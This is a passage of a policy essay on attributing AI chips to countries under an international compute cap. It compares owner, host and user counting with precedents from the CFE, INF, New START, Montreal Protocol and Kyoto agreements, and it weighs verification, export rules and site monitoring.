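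A national ceiling, which resembles counting chips by owner, limited the weapons that each state could have anywhere in the treaty's area. A territorial ceiling, which resembles counting them by host, limited the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on each state's soil, including those of foreign forces. A state also needed a host's explicit consent before stationing weapons in the host's territory, unless the UN Security Council had authorized them.

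Suppose the United States stations a unit with 100 tanks in Germany. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks but no territorial ceiling, because none of its territory lies in the area. Germany had a national ceiling of 3,444 and a territorial ceiling of 4,704. Poland's two ceilings were both 1,730. The table shows which ceilings the 100 tanks would count against.

| What happens to the tanks | US national ceiling | German national ceiling | German territorial ceiling | Polish territorial ceiling |
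|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in Germany | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| They move to Poland | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The United States gives them to the German army in Germany | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| They return to Texas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a US tank unit in Germany moves to Poland, it still counts toward the US ceiling, and if the United States gives the tanks to Germany instead, they still count toward the ceiling for German territory. Tanks that leave the treaty area count toward neither ceiling, so having both would not have prevented the Soviet Union from avoiding the limits in 1990 by moving tanks out of the area.

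Hosting could also require a country to keep fewer weapons of its own. If Poland had 1,730 tanks at home, it would have to remove 100 before it could host the American unit permanently. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* notes that most countries, like Poland, had equal national and territorial ceilings. Only seven countries, all in NATO, had a territorial ceiling for tanks that was higher than their national one. Together they could host 2,532 foreign tanks without reducing their own forces below their national ceilings, and Germany accounted for half of that total. Luxembourg, which was allowed no tanks of its own, could host 143.

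States could usually exceed a territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks for exercises and temporary deployments. In exceptional circumstances, Poland and many other states could exceed theirs by up to 459, though going more than 153 over required a conference of all the parties. The agreement did not say how long a temporary deployment could last, so a host could have kept extra forces for a long time if other governments tolerated it.

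The agreement also slowed the transfer of weapons allowances between allies. A state could raise its national ceiling only if others lowered theirs, and without everyone's consent it could add no more than 150 tanks in five years. NATO refused Russia's repeated requests for territorial ceilings on aircraft and helicopters, so the agreement counted these weapons, which could cross borders fastest, only by owner.

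#### Why the two ceilings never took effect

All thirty states had to ratify the 1999 agreement, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine approved it, and Ukraine never formally completed the process. NATO governments refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the agreement was signed. Breakaway regions in both countries kept the dispute unresolved, as Graef describes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew on November 7, 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

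The double count was not the main obstacle. Thirty countries agreed on both sets of numbers, which is some evidence that governments could negotiate a two-account system for chips, though not of how they would behave under one.

The delay also left Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia without arms limits. They joined NATO in 2004 but did not belong to the 1990 treaty, which had no provision for new members, and they could not join the adapted treaty until it took effect. Russia objected to this gap. A member of a chip agreement might object in the same way if a rival's allies stayed outside the agreement and hosted data centers.

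### The INF Treaty's worldwide ban

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, wherever they were. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary of the negotiations, the United States wanted global limits from the start, but in late 1985 it proposed a limit of 140 launchers in Europe for each side, with proportionate reductions in Asia. In October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to a limit of 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe. In July 1987, Gorbachev accepted a complete ban.

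Mobility probably helps explain the change. The Soviet SS-20 missile could move quickly and had a range of 5,000 kilometers. If a treaty had limited it only in Europe, the Soviet Union could have kept missiles in Asia and moved them back to Europe in a crisis. Missiles in the eastern Soviet Union could also reach most of Asia.

A complete ban is also easier to verify than a cap. Under the 1986 formula, inspectors would have had to check that each country had no more than 100 warheads worldwide. Under the final treaty, any missile left after the three-year elimination period would be a violation. A chip agreement could not have this advantage, because its members would keep most of their chips.

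The worldwide rule made a missile's location irrelevant, but ownership still caused a dispute. West Germany had 72 Pershing IA missiles that carried American-owned warheads, and in 1987 the Soviet Union proposed including the warheads in the treaty. The United States replied that the treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles. West Germany ended the dispute by promising to dismantle its missiles if the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated theirs.

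The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it with a new ground-launched cruise missile.

### New START's ban on foreign bases

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided the problem of foreign hosts by prohibiting them. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead, and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), in "The World and Japan" Database, barred each country from basing these weapons outside its national territory. Submarines could visit foreign ports, and bombers could stay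 abroad temporarily if their government notified the other side. Both countries also promised not to transfer the weapons to anyone else, except under existing arrangements with other states.

Counting by owner and counting by host would therefore almost always have produced the same total. Neither country could reduce its total by sending or selling missiles to an ally. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*.

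The United States and Russia gave up little by accepting the ban on foreign bases, because long-range missiles can reach their targets from home. A similar ban for AI chips would stop American companies from owning data centers abroad, where they operate nearly half of all data centers outside the United States, measured by investment. It would also have to prohibit chip sales to foreign owners, which are a large part of Nvidia's business.

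### How chips differ from tanks and missiles

The Soviet Union could move 57,000 pieces of equipment by ordering its own army to do it. Governments own few of the world's AI chips, so under a cap many companies would each decide whether to relocate, and some would stay.

The Soviet army was also moving weapons that it no longer needed in Eastern Europe, and it could leave them in a depot at little cost. A company would gain nothing from sending chips to a warehouse, so it would need a powered building for them before moving them made sense. This difference suggests that installed chips would move more slowly than the tanks did, but it is weaker evidence about where new orders would go.

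Distance matters much more for tanks than for chips. The CFE Treaty's main purpose was to prevent a surprise attack in Europe, and a tank beyond the Urals was no use for one until someone brought it back. Moving a tank there therefore partly served the treaty's purpose, even when it saved the tank from destruction. Graef also credits the treaty with a lot of real disarmament, with estimates ranging from 50,000 to more than 70,000 pieces destroyed. A chip in a country outside an AI agreement can serve its owner as soon as it is running, so moving it there would completely defeat a cap meant to limit the world's computing power.

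None of these treaties needed rules for remote rental, because a tank has to be near the fighting to be useful. An AI chip can be used from another country, so a German company can train a model on an American chip in Texas.

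## Whether a counting rule can remove the gain from moving

A company held back by its country's cap has four ways to get more computing power without a home permit. It can install its own chips in a non-member country, or in an allied member country with room left under its cap. It can use chips at home that are owned by a company from a non-member country. Or it can rent chips that such a company runs in a non-member country.

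The table applies the earlier cost model to one new chip. The chip costs $10,000 a year at home and $11,500 abroad. A home permit costs $4,000, and nobody needs to pay for one abroad. Bringing in a foreign owner adds $1,200, the earlier upper estimate for the extra cost of a lease. Each figure in the table is the yearly gain or loss compared with the $14,000 the company would pay for a chip and a permit at home.

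| Route | Host counting | Owner counting | Counting on both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chip in a non-member country | +$2,500 | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Own chip in an ally with headroom | +$2,500 | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Non-member's chip, used at home | −$1,200 | +$2,800 | −$1,200 |
| Non-member's chip, rented in a non-member country | +$1,300 | +$1,300 | +$1,300 |

Host counting and owner counting each leave at least two routes open. Counting on both accounts leaves one of the four.

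### Counting a chip on two accounts

Under two-account counting, a chip counts for the owner's country and also for the host country. If they are the same country, it counts once. A country's total is then:

total = chips its companies own + chips on its soil − chips that are both

In the first Johor example, a US company owned the 100,000 H100-equivalents, so they would count toward both the American and Malaysian totals. Shipping them to a non-member would remove them only from the Malaysian total, and selling them to a non-member's company would remove them only from the American total.

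To get a chip off both accounts, a company has to change its location and its owner, and pay for both changes. In the notation of the cost model, this is worthwhile when

λ_h > (c_j − c_h) + m + t

For a new chip, m is zero, so escape is profitable once a home permit is worth more than $1,500 a year under host counting, $1,200 under owner counting, or $2,700 under two-account counting. If a permit were worth $2,000 a year, two-account counting would make all four routes unprofitable, while either simpler rule would leave companies at least one profitable route.

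The extra protection is weakest against developers that already rent, such as OpenAI. They would only have to switch suppliers, so their t might be close to zero. That would lower the threshold to about $1,500, the same as under host counting.

A US developer could also use an ally's headroom by renting chips that an allied company owns. If it rented from a British cloud company in Britain, the chips would count only toward the British total. At the costs in the table, the developer would save $1,300 a year per chip.

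The 1999 agreement on forces in Europe combined the same two tests but never took effect. Nuclear inspection rules also combine them, and those rules did take effect. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the International Atomic Energy Agency's model text for inspections, covers a state's peaceful nuclear work at home and any that it controls or has legal authority over abroad. But inspectors use that text to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, not to keep each country below a cap, so overlap between two countries' duties does little harm.

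### Totals larger than the number of chips

Under two-account counting, a chip can appear in more than one national total. Richardson and colleagues roughly estimate that the data centers US companies operate abroad have about 22 percent of the world's capacity. If those companies also owned the chips and every host joined the agreement, national totals would add up to at least 122 percent of the chips that exist.

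Counting each chip toward both its owner's country and its host country could loosen the cap. Suppose US companies own 10 million chips, with 8 million at home and 2 million in Malaysia, and Malaysian companies own none. The American total is 10 million and the Malaysian total is 2 million, although only 10 million chips exist. Negotiators set the caps at those totals. US companies then replace their Malaysian chips with new ones in Texas. The American total stays at 10 million, but the Malaysian total falls to zero, so Malaysian companies can add 2 million chips of their own. The two countries then have 12 million chips, and neither has exceeded its cap. To prevent this, negotiators would need a separate limit on the physical number of chips, or a rule that lowers a host's cap when foreign chips leave.

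The rule would also disadvantage countries that host foreign companies. Suppose Malaysia's cap is full and a slot there is worth $1,000 a year. A US company that builds in Malaysia needs both an American and a Malaysian slot and pays $16,500 per chip. In a non-member country with the same ordinary costs, it needs only the American slot and pays $15,500. Joining would therefore make Malaysia a more expensive host, and a neighbor that stayed out would take some of its business.

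Negotiators could give hosts a separate, larger ceiling for chips on their territory, as the 1999 agreement did for Germany. That would not give a US company any extra chips, because its chips would still count toward the American cap. But a leasing company from a non-member country has no owner's cap. It could fill the spare room under Malaysia's ceiling with chips and rent them all to American customers. To prevent this, the agreement would have to reserve the extra room for chips that members' companies own.

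### Checking the two accounts

The owner has the purchase orders and serial numbers, while the host government controls physical access to the building, so either can make the other's count hard to check.

Public data currently cover the owners of AI chips better than their locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking for large sites and did not try to find them all. Nusajaya is an exception, because the location is public but the owner is not.

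With two accounts, inspectors could compare the reports. If the United States declared 100,000 American chips in Johor and Malaysia declared 80,000, they would know to investigate the 20,000-chip difference there. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the amount that the sender states with the amount that the recipient measures, and the IAEA calls the gap the "shipper/receiver difference."

Comparing the two governments' reports would not catch an omission that benefits both. The United States and Malaysia, for example, would each gain a slot for every chip that neither reported. The comparison would also fail for a chip in a non-member country, because only the owner's government would file a report. Inspectors would then need production records as a third source.

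### Counting rented use

Two-account counting would still miss chips that a non-member's company runs in a non-member country and rents to a customer inside the agreement. A user test would count those chips on the customer's national account. It would only have to cover chips that are not already on a member's account, so it would not count the Johor campus a third time. In the cost model, the customer would then need a $4,000 permit and would lose $2,700 a year by renting abroad.

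Opponents of user tests point out that cloud companies often do not know who their customers are. American export officials have that problem because they rely on data centers in other countries to identify customers. Under a cap, the customer's own government could inspect its accounts at home. At the earlier estimate of $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, renting 100,000 would cost $1.5 billion a year. Even renting 758 H100s, the number at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply, would cost about $11 million a year, and a tax inspector could find a payment of that size.

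The customer's government has a reason not to look hard for hidden rentals, since they help its companies. Other members would want evidence from the data centers themselves. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work. One scheme they describe requires special hardware inside each data center and a separate facility that both sides have checked and trust. A non-member would have no duty to admit the hardware or the inspectors.

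A rule that counts rented chips also needs a unit of time. The simplest method is to add up the chip-hours a customer uses in a year and divide by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A company that used 876 million H100-hours would then count as using 100,000 H100s. But it could reach the same total by renting 1.2 million H100s for one month, which is enough for a very large training run. An agreement meant to limit training would have to count peak use as well as the average.

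A harder problem is that a company can buy a model's answers instead of computing power. If an American bank pays a developer in a non-member country for a chatbot, the developer is the user of the chips, and nothing counts toward the American total. An American developer could exploit this by licensing its model to an independent foreign company, which would run it and sell the answers to Americans. The agreement could treat the American developer as the user in that case, but it could not do so if a foreign developer had built its own model, because companies from member countries would be involved only as customers.

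### Keeping exported chips on the seller's account

An agreement could track chips from the factory instead of following the customer. A chip would stay on the account of the member that exported it until another member accepted it. If no member accepted it because the buyer was a non-member, it would stay on the exporter's account for as long as it worked.

The closest precedent is the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It calculates each country's consumption as

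consumption = production + imports − exports

Since January 1, 1993, however, a country cannot subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, according to *Article 3*, published by the UN Environment Programme. A country that produces 100 tons, imports 20, and exports 30 to members and 10 to non-members would have a consumption of 80 tons under the old rule and 90 under the new one.

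Nuclear inspections use a weaker version of the ozone treaty's rule. Under the IAEA's model agreement, an exporting state is responsible for nuclear material until the recipient state takes responsibility, which happens no later than when the material arrives. If the material will not be under inspection there, the exporter has to obtain the recipient's confirmation of the transfer within three months. A chip rule would need to keep the exporter responsible after arrival, as the ozone treaty does.

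Exporter liability would affect the remaining route in the same way as a user test. A manufacturer would need a $4,000 permit for each chip it sold to a non-member and would add that cost to the price. It would need the permit whoever eventually rented the chip, so nobody would have to identify the customer.

The ozone treaty counts chemicals by yearly flow, but a chip keeps working for several years, so the agreement would need to decide when to stop counting an exported chip. If it stopped after four years and the chips ran for six, the last two years of use would go uncounted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats even broken chips in its members' territory as working until officials certify their destruction. A company from a non-member country would have to let inspectors in to get the same certificate.

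The other problem is deciding which member counts as the exporter. A typical Nvidia chip is designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, with memory that may come from South Korea. If new chips first counted toward the manufacturer's country, Taiwan would need an enormous cap. Counting them toward the seller's home country would be more practical. Nvidia's chips would then count toward the US cap, and each unaccepted chip in a non-member country would leave American companies one fewer slot. The US government would probably allow few such sales.

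### Refusing to supply non-members

Members could also ban the sales. The Montreal Protocol did this for its first group of chemicals on the same day that it stopped countries from subtracting exports to non-members. According to UNEP's *Article 4*, members must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and they may not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exporting equipment that would help non-members produce them. For AI, equivalent rules would cover chipmaking machines and government-backed loans for data centers.

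The treaty lets members trade with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. An AI agreement could copy this exception, so that a country unwilling or unable to sign could keep buying chips if it accepted a cap in practice. Taiwan is the obvious case. It does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows that treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

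Nuclear suppliers have used a milder condition. A United Nations document (2000) describes understandings that let states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty buy nuclear material if they accepted inspections of it, but barred them from reselling it to another state outside the treaty that refused inspections. A similar rule for chips would let a non-member's cloud company buy them if it declared their location and its large customers.

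Even an imperfect ban could remove the remaining gain. By the earlier estimates, the servers for one H100-equivalent cost about $24,000, and each extra dollar on the price adds 24 cents to the yearly cost. A smuggler's markup of 23 percent would therefore remove the $1,300 gain. For a developer that already rents, and so gains the full $2,500, it would take a markup of 43 percent. Buyers of smuggled servers would also lose repairs, software support and access to bank loans.

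Many chips could still be smuggled. The draft agreement estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A ban also depends on covering all the important manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is realistic today, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If China stayed outside, its own chipmakers would be the main gap.

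### Charging for computing from outside

Members could charge for foreign rentals instead of counting them in any account. The model is the EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from producing them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The levy is meant to stop companies from avoiding the EU's carbon price by producing elsewhere.

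For AI, a member's company would pay a charge for each hour it rented on chips not on any member's account. A $4,000 permit covers 8,760 hours, so the matching charge would be about 46 cents per H100-hour, or about 27 percent of the rent estimated earlier. The government would have to adjust the charge as the permit price changed, or the gain from renting abroad would return.

A charge can remove the gain from moving without limiting the number of chips. A company that badly needed computing power would pay the 46 cents and rent another 100,000 chips. Members that cared most about the world total would prefer a user test, which would require the company to get a permit. The charge would suit governments that could not agree on a user test but did not want to penalize companies for building at home.

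A rule that counted imported computing would be easy to apply to a cloud invoice but hard to apply to an AI model. An inspector can estimate a ton of steel's emissions from the furnace that made it, but a finished model is a file, and only the developer's records show how many chip-hours went into training it. The Montreal Protocol raised a similar issue, and it required its members to study by 1994 whether they could restrict imports of products made with the banned chemicals but no longer containing them.

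### Combining the remedies

The four remedies for rented use cover different chips. In each case in the table, a company from a non-member country owns the chip and runs it in a non-member country.

| Chip and user | User test | Border charge | Exporter liability | Supply ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip from a member's manufacturer, member's company uses it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
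| Chip from a non-member's manufacturer, member's company uses it | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chip exported before the agreement, member's company uses it | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New chip from a member's manufacturer, only non-members use it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chip from a non-member's manufacturer, only non-members use it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

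A user test and exporter liability together would cover every case except the last, but they would count some chips twice. If an American company rented a new Nvidia chip in a non-member country, the chip would count once for the seller and once for the user. The agreement could avoid this by treating the user's country as the member that accepts the chip, which would remove the chip from the exporter's account.

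No counting rule can cover the last case, because no member makes, owns, hosts or uses the chip. It also isn't relocation in the usual sense, unless the company left a member country and took its staff and customers with it. Such chips would still add to leakage if a cap inside the agreement made foreign developers more competitive.

Few existing proposals deal with rented use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, but only three included export controls on AI chips, and two included customer checks by companies that rent out computing power. One restricted cloud access for non-members.

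The restriction in the draft agreement would apply to non-members that rent chips inside member countries, not to members that rent chips in non-member countries. The draft lists the restriction only as a possible addition. By default, it would let non-members rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring what the chips did.

### One ceiling for an alliance

None of these measures stops a company from renting chips from an allied country, since the ally is a member and the chips are correctly counted toward its total. A rival country would object to this more than an inspector would. The most direct remedy is to set a single ceiling for the whole alliance.

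The EU met its first international climate target by pooling its members' emissions limits. Under the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), countries that agreed to act jointly met their commitments as long as their combined emissions stayed within their combined limits. The *Montreal Protocol*, which covers ozone-depleting chemicals, similarly lets members of a regional organization meet their consumption limits together.

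A shared ceiling for an alliance has to leave out the unused room under its members' caps. In the earlier example, the home country has a cap of 10 million chips and its three allies have caps totaling 6 million. The four countries want 14.5 million chips in all, so a ceiling equal to the sum of their caps, 16 million, would not restrict them. If negotiators based the ceiling on the chips already installed, the alliance would get 11.5 million. The rival and its one ally, with 10 million and 1.5 million, would get the same.

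If the allies share one ceiling and it binds, every permit comes from the same pool and has the same price. The difference λ_h − λ_j is then zero for any two allies, so companies would build wherever ordinary costs were lowest. This holds whichever ally owns the chips, including when they are rented within the alliance.

Allied companies would have to bid against much larger ones for those permits. If American companies bought nearly all of them, a British startup might find none left, even though Britain had hosted few chips before. The alliance could reserve part of the ceiling for each member, but it would then have separate caps again, and it would need to stop members from renting out their shares.

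Negotiators would also need a rule for new allies. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a change in a regional organization's membership did not affect commitments its members had already made. A similar rule would keep the United States from raising its alliance's ceiling halfway through the agreement by recruiting a country with unused room under its own ceiling. A country in neither alliance could still rent its spare capacity to both, unless the user test also covered chips on members' accounts.

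*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* offers a looser alternative. It lets any member transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined total stays within the limits and both report the transfer. A similar rule for chips would let the home country openly buy its allies' unused allowance. The rival would see each transfer, but the home country's companies would still get more chips.

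### A reference date before the talks

The rules described so far would apply once an agreement was in force, and companies could move before then. The ozone treaty dates from September 1987 but sets its limits relative to production in 1986, so no country could raise its allowance by producing more during the final talks. The Kyoto Protocol used 1990 as its main reference year, seven years before governments adopted it.

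The stock of AI chips is growing too fast to cap members at their holdings on a past date. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, last year's holdings are 40 percent of today's, and a cap at that level would force members to switch off the other 60 percent. Negotiators could instead use the past date to set each country's share and choose the total separately. A country that had 5 percent of members' chips on that date would get 5 percent of whatever total they agreed on.

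China would probably object to shares based on a period when export controls had held it back. The ozone treaty had to make allowance for a similar problem with developing countries, and it lets members exceed one of its production limits by up to 15 percent of their 1986 level, partly to supply those countries.

A reference date can also fix whose accounts a chip counts on. If a company moved or sold a chip after that date, the chip would stay on the same accounts until another member accepted it. The Soviet Union could reduce the number of tanks it had to eliminate by moving tanks before signing day. An earlier reference date would have removed that advantage, though it might have made the Soviet Union less willing to sign.

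For chips, the protection from a reference date would fade quickly. At the same growth rate, chips that existed on that date would make up only 16 percent of the world's stock after two years, and newer chips have no earlier account to be counted in. The reference date would matter most under an agreement that required cuts.

### Monitoring sites instead of setting national totals

An agreement could avoid the attribution problem by not assigning chip totals to countries. The most detailed proposal of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit what companies may do with chips, wherever the chips are. Member countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need their approval and monitoring.

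Within 120 days, each member would declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) on its territory. The declaration would give the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored building and use them remotely. If the agreement's council called for a special inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

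A company would gain nothing by moving chips from Texas to Malaysia if the United States and Malaysia were both members of the draft agreement, because the same training limit would apply in both countries. Selling the chips would make no difference. Renting abroad would help only if a non-member had enough chips, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, and a country that left the agreement would have to give up its large clusters or disable them. Against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

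The draft would do less for a government that worries about how many chips a rival has. A country could have any number of chips as long as it used them only for permitted work. If it then broke the agreement, it could reach the banned level of training in less than three hours with 100,000 H100s, or in about 17 minutes with one million. It would then matter a great deal which country had the chips and who could get to them first.

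Monitoring also has to be much more thorough than counting. If inspectors missed a site with 1,000 H100s, a national total of 10 million would be off by only 0.01 percent, but in about 12 days those chips could complete a training run that the draft prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites might miss sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

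Developers might also spread one training run across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could combine sites with about 5,000 chips each for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. Harack and colleagues assume the same in their plans. Spreading out a run would affect national totals less, because 20 sites with 5,000 chips each count the same as one with 100,000.

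The two approaches could share a registry. Once inspectors had a list of chips with their serial numbers, owners and locations, governments could count the chips by host, by owner or both ways. They could then monitor the largest sites closely and rely on national totals for the rest.

Under another option in the draft, its council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This would put the shadow price on the chip itself, so every buyer would pay the same amount for scarcity, whether the chip goes to Texas, Johor or a non-member country. In the cost model, λ then drops out of every comparison between sites, owners and suppliers, so none of the four routes saves anything.

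This works only if all the important manufacturers obey the limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a limit. The limit would also let the market decide who gets the chips. American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power and could outbid almost everyone for the new supply. China would have little reason to accept that, and if it asked for a guaranteed share, negotiators would again have to decide which chips counted as Chinese.
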